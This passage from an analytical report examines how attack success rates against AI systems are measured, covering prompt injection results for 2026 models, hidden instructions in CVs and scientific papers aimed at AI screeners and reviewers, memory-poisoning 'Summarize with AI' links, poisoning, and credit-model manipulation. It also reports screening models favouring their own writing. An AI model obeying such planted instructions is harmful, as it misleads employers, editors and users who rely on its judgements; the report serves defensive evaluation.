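If the attacker learns from failures, later attempts are more likely to succeed than earlier ones, and the formula can give too low a figure. In the competition with 13 models, successes against several models began to climb faster after 4,000 to 9,000 attempts. Dziemian and colleagues think participants had found methods that worked and were reusing them. A real defender can learn too, for example by blocking a sender after the third suspicious email, but no repeated test described here allowed for that.

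The attacker in the threat model determines whether an assessor needs the success rate for one attempt or for many. A criminal who sends one email to each of 1,000 companies, with a 5% success rate, can expect about 50 successes, whether or not the attempts are independent. A criminal who sends ten emails to one company, with the same success rate per email, has between a 5% and a 40% chance of getting in, if neither side learns from earlier attempts. Only a test with repeated attempts can narrow this range.

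### Rates reported in 2026

The models in these early tests are out of date, and developers now publish injection results for new models in system cards, the safety reports that accompany a release. The table lists several results from 2026, all for attacks that use hidden instructions. The results for Anthropic's Claude models come from VentureBeat's articles on the Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8 system cards. Those for OpenAI's models come from TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

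| Model and month | Attacks | What the developer counted | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, February | Agent using a graphical interface, no added safeguards | One attempt | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February | The same | At least one success in 200 attempts | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, May | Professional testers in 129 web environments, no added safeguards | Share of all attempts, ten per environment | 31.5% |
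| GPT-5.6 Sol, August | Written by GPT-Red | Share of all attempts | 3.77% |
| GPT-6 Astra, September | OpenAI's automated GPT-Red tests | Share of all attempts | 0.21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, September | 1,810 attacks from Gray Swan competitions | At least one success in 15 attempts per scenario | 27.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra, September | The same | At least one success in 15 attempts per scenario | 8.5% |

The figures for Claude Opus 4.8 (31.5%) and GPT-6 Astra (0.21%) in the table's last column come from different tests, so they don't show that GPT-6 Astra resists injection 150 times better. Human professionals attacked the Claude model through a browser without added safeguards, while an automated attacker tested the OpenAI model in other settings, and nobody knows what either model would have scored on the other's test.

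GPT-5.6 Sol appears twice, at 3.77% and 27.0%, and both figures are correct. The 3.77% is the success rate for attacks that hide instructions in content the model reads. When GPT-Red addressed the model directly, as a user would, only 0.05% of attacks worked. A supplier who advertises the 0.05% rate for an agent that reads strangers' email is citing the wrong test, because those emails can contain hidden instructions.

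### Why rates from different tests disagree

The same number of successful attacks can give different success rates, depending on the total used. In the competition with 13 models, participants could read the agent's reply to an attack before deciding whether to submit the attack for judging. The 8,648 successes were 3.2% of all attempts but 12.8% of submissions. The earlier competition had about 62,000 successes in 1.8 million attempts, or 3.4%, but *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* gives an overall rate of 12.7%, probably because it counts successes per user session, and a session could include several attempts.

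Testers can also count the environments in which at least one attempt succeeded, instead of counting successful attempts. In the test of Claude Opus 4.8, which made ten attempts in each environment, 31.5% of all attempts succeeded. The same rate would result if all ten attempts succeeded in 31.5% of the environments and none succeeded in the rest, or if about three succeeded in every environment. The attackers would have got through in 31.5% of the environments in the first case and in all of them in the second.

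The effect is large even for one model. Claude Opus 4.5 has at least five published rates, all from attacks collected by Gray Swan:

| What the testers counted | Rate for Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|
| Attempts in the competition that succeeded | 0.5% |
| Replayed attacks that had already beaten some model | 2.5% |
| Single attempts with strong attacks, in the benchmark | 4.7% |
| Competition scenarios in which anyone succeeded | 35% |
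| Success within 100 attempts, in the benchmark | 63% |

The three lowest rates are all for single attempts. They differ because the 0.5% includes every failed idea that a participant typed in, while the other two come from attacks that somebody had already selected because they worked.

Success rates also depend on whether an attack must be hidden from the user to count. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of competition attempts, but only about half of those replies also hid it from the user, which gives the reported 8.5%. Concealment is essential for an attack that secretly changes a summary, but a user who notices a money transfer a minute later may still have lost the money, so the 16% is closer to the risk for that kind of attack. AgentDojo counts successful attacks whether or not they are concealed.

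How well a model resists attack can depend on the tools it uses. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a coding environment but failed in 17.8% of single attempts in a graphical interface. Added safeguards, such as a separate filter, lowered its failure rate over 200 attempts in the graphical interface from 78.6% to 57.1%. Some organisers now test finished products. The AI company Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) mentions a three-week public contest, sponsored by several developers, in which people attack agents in the harnesses that customers use.

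Two results from "the Gray Swan benchmark" may not be comparable. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, Gray Swan held the competition in late 2025 and five more times by August 2026. Dziemian and colleagues planned new scenarios for each round. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes Claude Mythos 5.1 as the company's most robust model yet on an external injection benchmark. To compare it with GPT-6 Astra, a buyer would have to know that both developers used attacks from the same rounds, the same number of attempts and the same safeguards.

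Comparisons within one test are more reliable than comparisons between tests. In the browser test, the attack success rate fell from 50.7% for Anthropic's earlier Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 31.5% for Opus 4.8 and 5.9% for Mythos Preview, an unreleased model. These figures are good evidence that newer Claude models are harder to hijack through a browser, but weaker evidence of how often a real attacker would succeed.

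Astra resisted injection better than Sol in both of OpenAI's tests, but the improvement was larger against automated attacks. Their success rate fell by a factor of 18, from 3.77% against Sol to 0.21% against Astra, while the success rate of competition attacks fell by a factor of about three, from 27.0% to 8.5%. Part of the difference may come from training, because OpenAI trained both models against automated attackers of the GPT-Red type, which the automated test resembles more closely than the competition attacks do.

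The competition attacks have a different weakness. Participants almost certainly wrote them for other models, because they come from rounds held no later than April 2026 and OpenAI released Astra in September. The results therefore don't show how often attacks would succeed if skilled people spent a few weeks writing them for Astra itself, which matters given the rise from 11% to 81% in CAISI's test.

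A success rate of zero needs the same caution. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) discussed a public challenge in which about 6,000 injection attempts all failed. By the rule of 3, this puts the true success rate below 0.05%, but only for attackers like those who took part. Willison thinks training has made injection much harder, but he advises against using an agent where a successful attack could do irreversible damage. A company can follow this advice without estimating the success rate, for instance by letting an agent read every email and draft every reply but having a person approve each payment.

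## Applicants who manipulate automated hiring, review and credit decisions

When a model ranks job applicants, reviews scientific papers or scores borrowers, the most likely attacker is the person whose case it is judging, whereas someone who hijacks an email agent is usually a stranger to its user. Barach points out in *ResumeShield* (2026) that a CV screener reads a document supplied by the candidate. This attacker has a strong motive and does not need to break into anything. Applicants are also expected to present themselves well, so a tester has to decide which changes count as an attack.

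### CVs with hidden messages

In *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models* (2026), Baxi, Xu and colleagues had two models rank pools of ten invented CVs for an IT support job. In the basic experiment, one CV contained an extra sentence that either praised the candidate or told the model to rate them above everyone else. The team ran each version 100 times and compared the CV's rank with and without the sentence.

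| Model | Extra sentence | Places gained, ten equal candidates | Places gained, less experienced candidate in a mixed pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Praise | 4.2 | 3.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Instruction | 4.1 | 6.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Praise | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Instruction | 2.4 | 2.6 |

Ten equal candidates have an average rank of 5.5, so one of them can gain at most 4.5 places on average. DeepSeek-V3.2 moved the cheating candidate up by nearly that much. In the mixed pools, half the candidates had ten years of experience and half had five. The less experienced half had an average starting rank of 8 at worst, so a gain of 6.5 places took them to an average of 1.5 or better. With this model and an instruction, weaker candidates usually outranked stronger ones, although Baxi and colleagues write that this happens "occasionally".

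The advantage shrank as more candidates cheated. With DeepSeek-V3.2, it had almost vanished once about eight of ten equal candidates cheated. Part of this decline is arithmetic. If *k* of the ten cheat and take the top *k* places, their average gain is (10 − *k*)/2, which is 4.5 places for one cheater but only 1 for eight. With eight cheaters, the two honest candidates would fall from an average rank of 5.5 to 9.5. A small gain per cheater therefore does not prove that the ranking is fair, and a test with several attackers should also report how the other candidates' ranks change.

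In *AI Security Beyond Core Domains*, Mu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested more kinds of hidden text on 150 pairs of real job adverts and LinkedIn profiles. The models rated each candidate as no match, a potential match or a strong match, and an attack succeeded if it raised the rating. With GPT-4o mini, invisible notes that falsely relaxed the job's requirements succeeded 97.5% of the time, while invisible keywords succeeded 6.6% of the time. Against GPT-5 mini, about 95% of attacks succeeded at its lowest reasoning setting and about 21% at a high one.

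Three people with hiring experience judged 61 pairs from the same dataset and unanimously rejected 19 of the candidates. The models rated 5.3% of these 19 as at least a potential match without an attack and 42.2% with one.

Mu and colleagues then instructed the model to reject anyone who tried to cheat. This lowered the attack success rate but also cut the share of unmanipulated applications that the model accepted from 46.2% to 33.7%. Combining the instruction with special training cut that share to 26.8%. An employer should therefore ask for both error rates, as with a fake-face detector.

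Real applicants seem to prefer a method that did badly in this test. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, searched 196,682 CVs from the recruitment company hireEZ and found hidden text in about 1%. In more than 90% of these CVs, the hidden text contained only skills, experience or similar content, with no instruction to the model. Some dated from 2019, before language models were common in hiring, so the applicants probably wanted to get past keyword filters. Zhang and colleagues did not measure whether the hidden text worked, but a tester who tries only hidden instructions will miss most of what these applicants do.

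### Better wording

An applicant can also gain an advantage without hiding anything. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) had language models write new versions of the summaries in 2,245 CVs that people had written before AI writing tools were common. Each model then chose between its own summary and the human one. Most of the larger models strongly preferred their own, even after the team controlled for writing quality.

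The reported bias of 67% to 82% is the difference between how often a model picks its own summary and how often it picks the human one. At 82%, it picks its own 91% of the time and the human one 9%. In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, candidates who used the employer's model were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified candidates with human-written CVs.

Rewording a CV can change a model's decision even when the rewording isn't meant to. Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, invented 102 candidates for 17 occupations and wrote each CV in several styles and layouts. A program checked that the facts stayed the same. Across six small open models, the new versions changed the results of between 28.5% and 45.6% of comparisons between two candidates. These figures include changes from a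 tie to a preference, and some of the changes may have corrected a mistake. Still, testers attacking such a model could record many successes even if the attack itself had no effect, so they need a control group of harmless edits.

### Papers that address their reviewers

Nikkei Asia's *'Positive review only'* (July 2025) reported that 17 preprints, papers that authors post online before formal review, contained hidden instructions telling AI tools to review them favourably. The lead authors came from 14 institutions in eight countries. Lin (2025), in *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, found 18 such papers by searching for typical phrases. Their authors had hidden the instructions in white text or tiny type. Most of the instructions only demanded praise or acceptance, but those in three papers outlined the whole review, including trivial weaknesses to mention.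 The true number of such papers is probably higher, because authors could hide instructions in the version they submit and remove them before posting the paper online.

Such an instruction can work only if it reaches the model. *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications* (Keuper, 2025) reports that ChatGPT read white and tiny text in a PDF but Google's Gemini chat service did not, apparently because it worked from an image of the page. Keuper then placed a request for praise or for criticism directly in the text of 1,000 papers submitted to ICLR, a large machine-learning conference. For three of the ten models, the table gives the share of papers that each model rated positively.

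| Model | No request | Request for praise | Request for criticism |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 54% | 100% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94% | 100% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 14% | 17% | 13% |

Human reviewers gave positive ratings 43% of the time. The request for praise raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's share of positive ratings by only six percentage points, because it already rated nearly everything positively. The request for criticism shows how completely a hidden sentence controlled its ratings. Llama 3.1 may have seemed resistant to the hidden request only because it followed instructions badly in general, since 56% of its ratings were numbers that the review form did not allow.

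*When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025) found a much smaller effect. A hidden instruction in 1,441 papers raised the average rating by about 0.35, to 7.21. An average does not show how many rejections became acceptances, which is what matters to an author. *When Reject Turns into Accept* (Sahoo, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) therefore introduced a measure that combines the rise in score with the change in decision.

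An author can also raise an AI reviewer's score by rewriting only the abstract. In *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had a model repeatedly rephrase abstracts and keep the versions that scored best, which took about five minutes and $1 per paper. They counted an attempt as successful if eight AI reviews of the new version were significantly better than eight of the original. About 38% of attempts on 80 rejected conference papers succeeded. Among these, the average rating rose by 1.31 points out of 10 with Gemini 3 Flash and by 0.88 with GPT-5.4 mini.

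Some of these successes may be due to chance, which can produce a significant improvement up to 5% of the time. Because the 38% is based on the best of three rewriting methods, that rate rises to as much as 14% (1 − 0.95³). The effect on conference papers is clearly larger than that. Li and colleagues also tried one method on 20 published papers from *Nature Communications*. It succeeded on four with Gemini 3 Flash but on only one with GPT-5.4 mini, which is no more than chance would produce.

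*The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) describes two similar experiments. Changes to the presentation raised scores by an average of 1.21 points in one and 0.45 points in the other.

### What a borrower can change

A credit model usually takes as input a table with one row per applicant and columns such as age, income and debt. Slightly changing many of the pixel values in a photograph still leaves a valid photograph, but similar changes to a loan application might make the applicant four years younger, give them 1.4 children and put their total debt below what they owe on one credit card.

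*Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (2025) reviews research on attacks that use tabular data. Of the 53 studies it examined on this point, 33 stopped the attack from changing fields that a person cannot alter, such as age or blood type. It also cites a finding that up to 99% of examples from generative models, which imitate the overall pattern of the data, were impossible records. If 600 of 1,000 such examples fooled a credit model but 990 of the 1,000 were impossible, at most 10 would be real successes, and the success rate would be at most 1% instead of 60%.

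*Investigating Imperceptibility of Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data* (He and Ouyang, 2024) reports how often attacks changed fields that applicants cannot change. In a German credit dataset, these are the applicant's sex and whether they are a foreign worker. If changing one of them turns a refusal into an approval, the lender may have a discrimination problem, but an applicant cannot use this as an attack if the lender checks their identity.

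*CaFA* (2025) presents an attack that keeps records valid and tries to change few fields by small amounts. For a lender, money and legal risk would be more realistic measures of an attack's difficulty than the number and size of the changes, because an applicant can understate a grocery bill for free, while forging a payslip is a crime. Success also depends on verification, and *Constrained Adaptive Attack* (2024) mentions research with a major bank in which staff could catch odd-looking applications by hand.

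Few tests include all of this. *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring* (2026) restricts four attacks to fields that can be changed and tests them on two datasets from peer-to-peer lending, in which individuals lend to one another online. The paper acknowledges that its attacks do not fully reflect verification, borrowers' motives or what they can feasibly do, and it recommends limiting the attacker's budget in future work.

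### Testing an invented credit model

Suppose a lender's model refuses anyone whose predicted chance of default is above 10%. The testers first list what applicants can change:

| Field | How an applicant could change it | Cost | Lender's check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | Cannot | – | Identity document |
| Missed payments | Cannot | – | Credit bureau |
| Income | Forge a payslip | Risk of prosecution | Payslip |
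| Card debt | Repay it, or move it to a friend for a month | The money repaid, or interest | Credit bureau, monthly |
| Living costs | Understate them | Nothing | None |
| Purpose of loan | Choose a safer-sounding one | Nothing | None |

They could then run the test like this:

1. Take 400 past borrowers who defaulted and whom the current model would refuse. Approving any of them would be a mistake. An earlier model approved these people, so they may differ from the lender's other refused applicants.
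2. Set the budget. The attacker can change up to three fields and spend $100, but cannot forge documents or see inside the model.
3. Allow three applications per person. The attacker learns only whether each one succeeded.
4. Put every application through the lender's normal checks as well as the model. Count a success only if a refusal becomes an approval after both.
5. Make harmless edits to the original 400 applications, such as rounding living costs to the nearest $10 or choosing an equally accurate description of the loan's purpose. Allow three attempts here too.
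6. Before looking at any results, set the acceptance criterion. The attack may succeed on at most 5 percentage points more borrowers than the harmless edits.

In this example, the attack wins approval for 60 of the 400 borrowers (15%), and the harmless edits win it for 12 (3%). The difference is 12 percentage points, or roughly 8 to 16 allowing for sampling error, so the model fails. The control group needs as many attempts as the attack because each extra try is another chance to cross the threshold by luck. With only one harmless edit per borrower, the control rate might have been 1%, which would have made the attack look more effective than it was.

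The testers should also record which fields the successful attacks used. If 45 of the 60 depended on understated living costs, the lender could ask for bank statements and repeat the test. The 3% is also worth investigating, because rounding a grocery bill should not change a loan decision.

### Where manipulation begins

*Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (2019) makes a widely used distinction between gaming, which changes the model's prediction without changing the true outcome, and improvement, which changes both. Li and colleagues apply a similar idea to papers. They count a rewording as an attack if it raises the AI reviewer's score but expert reviewers would rate the paper about the same.

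This line works well for measuring a model's weaknesses but is too strict as a rule for applicants, because it covers things that most people consider fair. A better definition of manipulation also requires that the applicant stated something false or hid something from the people who rely on the system.

An applicant who rewords a CV with the help of a careers guide has not gained any ability, so a higher rank counts as gaming under the first definition. But if the facts are true and visible, the applicant has done nothing wrong, and the new wording may even help a human reader notice relevant experience. The same applies to software such as *Synapse* (2026), which repeatedly rewrites a CV and keeps the versions with the best match scores. Technically, this is the same procedure as an attack. It becomes manipulation if the software adds a skill that the applicant lacks.

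Paying off a debt just before applying for a loan is harder to classify. An applicant who uses savings owes less afterward, which may lower the risk of default. One who borrows the money from a friend for a month owes as much as before, and leaving out that loan when the lender asks about other debts is manipulation. Both have the same card balance on the day of scoring, so the model cannot distinguish them. The lender could look at balances over six months instead.

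Suppose an applicant has a genuine certificate and mentions it in the last line of the CV because the model gives too much weight to whatever it reads last. Such a weakness is plausible, since Mu and colleagues found that the position of hidden text changed its success rate. Moving a true, visible sentence is legitimate, and the employer should fix the model. Repeating the certificate in white text is not legitimate, even though the statement is still true, because the recruiter cannot see what influenced the ranking.

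Not everyone accepts a line of this kind. *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* notes that the word "gaming" often carries a moral judgement, and it reports an argument that gaming can be a legitimate way for people to exercise control over decisions about them. *Gaming Helps! Learning from Strategic Interactions in Natural Dynamics* (2020) describes how gaming can inform the decision-maker. If applicants change a field and their later outcomes do not improve, the decision-maker learns that the field was a poor guide. A lender would need years of defaults to learn this, and would bear the losses.

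The causal definition also requires knowledge that lenders may not have. *Linear Classifiers that Encourage Constructive Adaptation* (2020) notes that it is hard to distinguish features that affect the true outcome from those that only correlate with it. People with low card debt may default less because debt itself makes repayment harder, or because careful people borrow less. Paying off the debt makes someone a safer borrower only in the first case.

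Researchers also disagree about whether it is acceptable to hide instructions in a paper. Some who did so said they wanted to catch reviewers who used AI against the rules. Lin replies that a neutral instruction, such as one to review a different paper, would have caught these reviewers without asking for praise. The organisers of ICML, another large machine-learning conference, had forbidden their reviewers to use language models, but they still called hidden requests for a good review misconduct in a statement quoted by Willison (2025). They compared such a request to offering a bribe to someone who is not supposed to take one. They accepted hidden text that only detects AI use, which *Publish to Perish* (2025) also defends.

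In 2026, ICML's organisers set such a trap themselves by hiding instructions in submissions that would subtly influence any AI-written review (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, 2026). They identified 506 reviewers who had broken the rules and rejected 497 papers connected with them. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference's use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) reports objections to a similar trap at another conference, NeurIPS. The computer scientist Sören Auer argued that treating reviewers as suspects damages the trust that peer review depends on.

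A tester does not have to settle these disputes, but should report honest presentation and deception separately because they call for different fixes. If 10% of refused applicants get through by lying about their living costs, the lender can check those costs, but if they get through by rewording a true statement, nobody has cheated and the lender has to change the model.

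## How often AI systems are attacked in practice

Zhang and colleagues found hidden text in about 1% of the CVs in the hireEZ collection. They could calculate this rate because they knew how many CVs they had searched. Most evidence about real attacks on AI systems includes at most a count of attacks, which isn't enough to calculate a rate, and some of it relies on people's memories.

### What practitioners have noticed

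Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, asked 139 people who worked with machine learning whether anyone had circumvented their AI systems. The survey predates ChatGPT, so it is now mainly of historical interest. Of the 139, 24 (17.3%) said yes, and they described very different things:

| What happened | People |
|---|---|
| Evasion of a model | 3 |
| Poisoning of a model | 2 |
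| Data breach, probably unrelated to the model | 6 |
| Ordinary attack, such as theft of computing power | 4 |
| Nothing described, or too little to classify | 9 |

Only five people (3.6%) reported an attack on a model, and not all five cases are clear. Two concerned self-driving vehicles that misread images, and the respondents doubted that anyone had caused the errors on purpose. Without these two, the share is 2.2%. It would be 14.4% if every data breach and every unclear answer was an attack on a model. In one of the clearer cases, a partner company's employees, who labelled training data and feared that automation would replace them, stalled or sabotaged the work.

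These percentages are not yearly rates, because the question covered any time in the past, and they don't account for how many systems each respondent worked on. The sample may also lean towards people who know about attacks. Grosse and colleagues recruited partly in online communities, including one for a software tool that tests resistance to attack, and nine people they contacted declined because they knew too little or thought the topic irrelevant to them. On the other hand, respondents could report only attacks they had noticed, so the percentages may leave out others.

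### How often outsiders have access

In a second survey, reported in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) asked 271 practitioners between April and July 2023 who could access the data and the model, and compared their answers with the assumptions in research papers. Only 4.1% described a system that would allow a white-box evasion attack by an outsider, while 34.6% described one that would allow a black-box attack.

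Many black-box attacks need a lot of queries. The last column shows how many of 11 published methods need each number.

| Queries an outsider can make | Practitioners | Published methods |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5% | – |
| Fewer than 100 | 15.5% | 2 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% | 8 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% | 1 |
| More than 100,000 | 1.1% | 0 |
| Unlimited | 15.6% | – |
| No answer | 19.1% | – |

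Few companies set their query limit at the number most attack methods need, but a method also works on systems with higher limits. One that needs 1,000 queries would work on about 24% of these systems, and one that needs only a handful would work on about 44%. More efficient attacks could therefore nearly double the number of exposed systems, even if no company changed its settings.

Among practitioners, 6.6% said that outsiders could access their training data. Of 16 papers on poisoning, 13 assumed that the attacker could alter 10% to 30% of the data, and the other three assumed more. Grosse and colleagues conclude that researchers often overestimate what attackers can do. Souly and colleagues have since shown that a small number of documents can be enough to create a backdoor, whatever their share of the training data, so that conclusion is less reassuring for backdoors than it was in 2023.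 An attacker who can reach only 1% of a million training examples can still alter 10,000 of them. In addition, 48.1% of practitioners fine-tuned models made by someone else, which an attacker might already have tampered with.

The survey counted access by outsiders, so the employees who sabotaged the labels would not appear in these figures. It also left out people who worked only with products such as ChatGPT, so it provides little information about today's email and web agents. Access only gives an attacker the opportunity to act. Under the FAIR model, the survey therefore helps to estimate how often attackers could come into contact with a system, but not how many of them would act.

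### What attackers did to deployed filters

Spam and phishing filters have the longest record of daily attacks of any AI systems. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) examines whether real attackers use the mathematical methods in research papers. The gradients in the title are the calculations behind white-box attacks.

The team searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms, and found no incident caused by adversarial examples. It then obtained data from a security company whose phishing detector had been unsure about roughly 9,000 web pages in July 2022. The vast majority of these pages were unlike anything in the training data. In a small subset of the rest, the team found the cropped and blurred images described at the start of this report, along with other tricks that attackers have used for decades.

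This sample leaves out the most successful evasions. *Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?* (Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues, 2023) describes a detector of this kind, which blocks pages it confidently identifies as imitations of a known brand, lets through those with low confidence scores, and sends the rest to a human reviewer. A phishing page that fooled the detector completely would receive a low score and never reach the reviewer. If any attackers used gradients successfully, their pages would be missing from the 9,000.

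Researchers can also find evasions through recipients' reports. In *A Closer Look At Modern Evasive Phishing Emails*, Boulila, Dacier and colleagues studied messages that employees at five companies reported over ten months. All of these messages had passed the companies' filters, though not all of the filters necessarily used AI. This method misses attacks that fooled the recipient as well as the filter.

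When two methods search the same traffic for attacks, the overlap between their findings gives a rough estimate of how many attacks both missed. Suppose reviewers find 200 phishing pages in a month, users report 100, and 40 pages are on both lists. The reviewers found 40% of the pages that users reported. If they also found 40% of all phishing pages, there were 500 in total, and 240 are on neither list. The true number is higher if pages that fool the software also tend to fool people. A bank could make the same estimate for forged loan applications by comparing its automatic checks with its fraud investigators' findings.

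Apruzzese and colleagues also describe Facebook's spam filter, which has four layers. The first layers stop attacks that rely on many attempts, and few messages reach the last layer, where deep learning is most useful. The sender gets no immediate answer and may not know that a model was involved. An attack that needs 500 quick answers from the model would probably fail here, even if it works in a laboratory.

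Attackers may not need such methods. In a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past a detector, the first- and third-placed teams relied only on their knowledge of phishing. The winners needed 320 queries and the third-placed team 608. The third-placed team submitted its solution first and the winners submitted last, so the attack that used the fewest queries may have taken the most time.

The team does not claim to have proved that attackers never compute gradients. It is rarely possible to tell from a finished phishing page whether its author used a program or made a lucky guess. As recently as May 2026, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS*, a paper on network intrusion detection, cited the team for the statement that there is no concrete evidence of a real intruder using gradients. The paper repeated the older finding without a new search.

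### Collections of incidents

Few incidents have been published. In *When Your AI Becomes a Target*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2024) combined earlier reports with newly collected ones, for a total of 32. They note that published reports leave out crucial information about the company and its system, which prevents a thorough study of the attackers' motives.

MITRE, a non-profit organisation that does research for the US government, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI that includes case studies. In *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025) removed the case studies that lacked a detailed second source and those in which people had done everything by hand. They added some well-known research attacks and ended up with eight cases. Only one clearly involved criminals who made money. Fraudsters in China used stolen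 photographs and deepfakes to pass a tax office's face recognition check, then collected $77 million with false invoices. Most of the others were academic experiments or weaknesses that somebody had reported to the company.

The second filter excluded the 2016 case in which Twitter users taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay to post racist messages, because they did so without any software. But Apruzzese and colleagues found that real attackers use such simple manual methods. A count that includes only attackers who use machine learning will therefore be low even if attacks on AI systems are common.

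An attack also has to pass through several stages before it appears in any collection:

recorded incidents = attacks × share noticed × share recognised as attacks × share made public

If victims notice half of all attacks, recognise 80% of those as attacks and publish half of the ones they recognise, 32 records correspond to 160 attacks. If the shares are 10%, 50% and 10%, the same 32 records correspond to 6,400. Nobody has measured these shares, so incident collections can show which methods attackers have used but not how often they attack. Banks and employers also have a good reason not to publish a successful manipulation, since others might learn from the report how to repeat it.

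### Companies that plant instructions in AI assistants

Many websites have a "Summarize with AI" button that opens the visitor's AI assistant with a request already filled in. A field count by Microsoft (2026) found that some of these requests also tell the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. If the assistant follows the instruction, it stores this in its memory, the notes it keeps between conversations, and may favour the company weeks later. Although Microsoft calls the practice "AI Recommendation Poisoning", it is decision manipulation by injected instruction and does not involve training data.

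Over 60 days, Microsoft's researchers examined links to AI assistants in email traffic and found 50 different requests of this kind from 31 companies. The companies were in fields including finance, health and legal services, and one sold security products. All were real businesses, and none were known criminals. Microsoft traced the practice to free tools that let website owners add such a button by installing a plugin.

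The figure of 50 is a count of different texts, so it does not show how many people received or clicked the links. Microsoft gives no success rate, but reports that the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that some earlier attacks on its own Copilot no longer worked. The search it recommends to customers looks for words such as "remember" and "trusted", so it would miss a request phrased differently. A search of email links would also miss buttons that nobody had emailed and instructions hidden in the text of a web page.

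These findings still change the picture from the earlier surveys, because an assessor who considers only criminals and hostile governments would overlook the marketing departments of legitimate companies. Like the applicants who hide keywords in their CVs and the researchers who hide instructions in their papers, these companies have an obvious motive, need to spend little and apparently have little fear of being caught.

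### The case against putting robustness first

Raff and colleagues use the scarcity of recorded attacks to argue that most companies should improve the security of the whole system before they try to make their models robust, meaning hard to fool even with inputs designed to fool them. Their argument has four premises.

The first is that robustness is expensive. Training a robust model can take 100 to more than 1,000 times as much computing power, and the result is usually less accurate on ordinary cases. They calculate how much accuracy is worth giving up. Suppose every attack on the ordinary model succeeds, while the robust model errs on attacks no more often than on other cases. If *p* is the share of cases that are attacks and *A* is the ordinary model's accuracy, and if all errors cost the same, then

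largest acceptable loss of accuracy = *p* × *A*

If an ordinary model is right 95% of the time when not attacked, and 1% of cases are attacks, a robust model has to be right at least 94.05% of the time to match it, which allows a loss of 0.95 percentage points. This calculation assumes that attacks always succeed against the ordinary model and never against the robust one. These assumptions favour the robust model, because real attacks often fail against ordinary models and adaptive attacks often beat robust ones. The calculation also leaves out the cost of training.

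But a successful attack may cost far more than an ordinary mistake. An honest borrower who was wrongly approved may repay part of the loan, while a fraudster disappears with all of it. If an attack costs *k* times as much, the acceptable loss becomes *kpA* / (1 − *p* + *kp*). For the model with 95% accuracy, this gives, in percentage points:

| Share of cases that are attacks | Same cost | 10 times the cost | 100 times the cost |
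|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 0.1% | 0.1 | 0.9 | 8.6 |
| 1% | 0.95 | 8.7 | 48 |

A robust model that is two points less accurate is a bad choice in most of this table but a very good one in the lower right. Whether to choose it depends on the number of attack attempts, which the surveys and incident collections don't provide.

The second premise is that attacks are rare. For an average company, Raff and colleagues rate the probability of poisoning and white-box attacks as near zero, and the probability of other evasion attacks as low to medium. They acknowledge that these ratings are based on their own judgement.

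According to the third premise, attackers usually have an easier way to get what they want. Someone who has broken into a hospital's network can edit a patient's record instead of crafting a misleading scan. The premise is convincing for intruders but much less so for job applicants, who cannot edit the employer's database. They control only their CV, so manipulating the model's input may be their easiest method.

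The fourth premise is that ordinary measures can deal with much of the risk at lower cost. A company can digitally sign each training example and its label, which reveals later tampering, or require customers to identify themselves before they query the model. It can also have people carefully recheck a random sample of decisions, which would help to show how often decisions are manipulated. If a lender rechecks 3,000 random applications and finds no manipulation, the rule of 3 puts the true share of manipulated applications below 0.1%. If the checkers would recognise only half of manipulated applications, the limit is 0.2%.

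The strongest objection is to the second premise. Few recorded attacks may mean only that companies are bad at noticing them, since there is no alarm when someone fools a model. Even an accurate count of past attacks would be a poor guide if attacks are getting easier. In 2022, using the methods in research papers took some expertise. By 2026, OpenAI's automated attacker was beating human competitors at prompt injection, authors could have a model optimise an abstract for about $1, and website owners could install a plugin. These points weaken any estimate of next year's attacks on lenders that relies on how few there were before, though they don't show how many to expect.

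Raff and colleagues partly agree. They expect attacks on models to become the easiest route eventually, as companies close the others, and advise companies to include robustness in their long-term plans. They recommend working on it now for governments and their suppliers, for companies whose models become part of other companies' products, and for targets that offer attackers a high reward, such as banks. Their advice is therefore reasonable for a shop that predicts next month's sales with an internal model, but a bank that scores loan applications from the public falls under their exceptions.

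### Threat-led testing of banks

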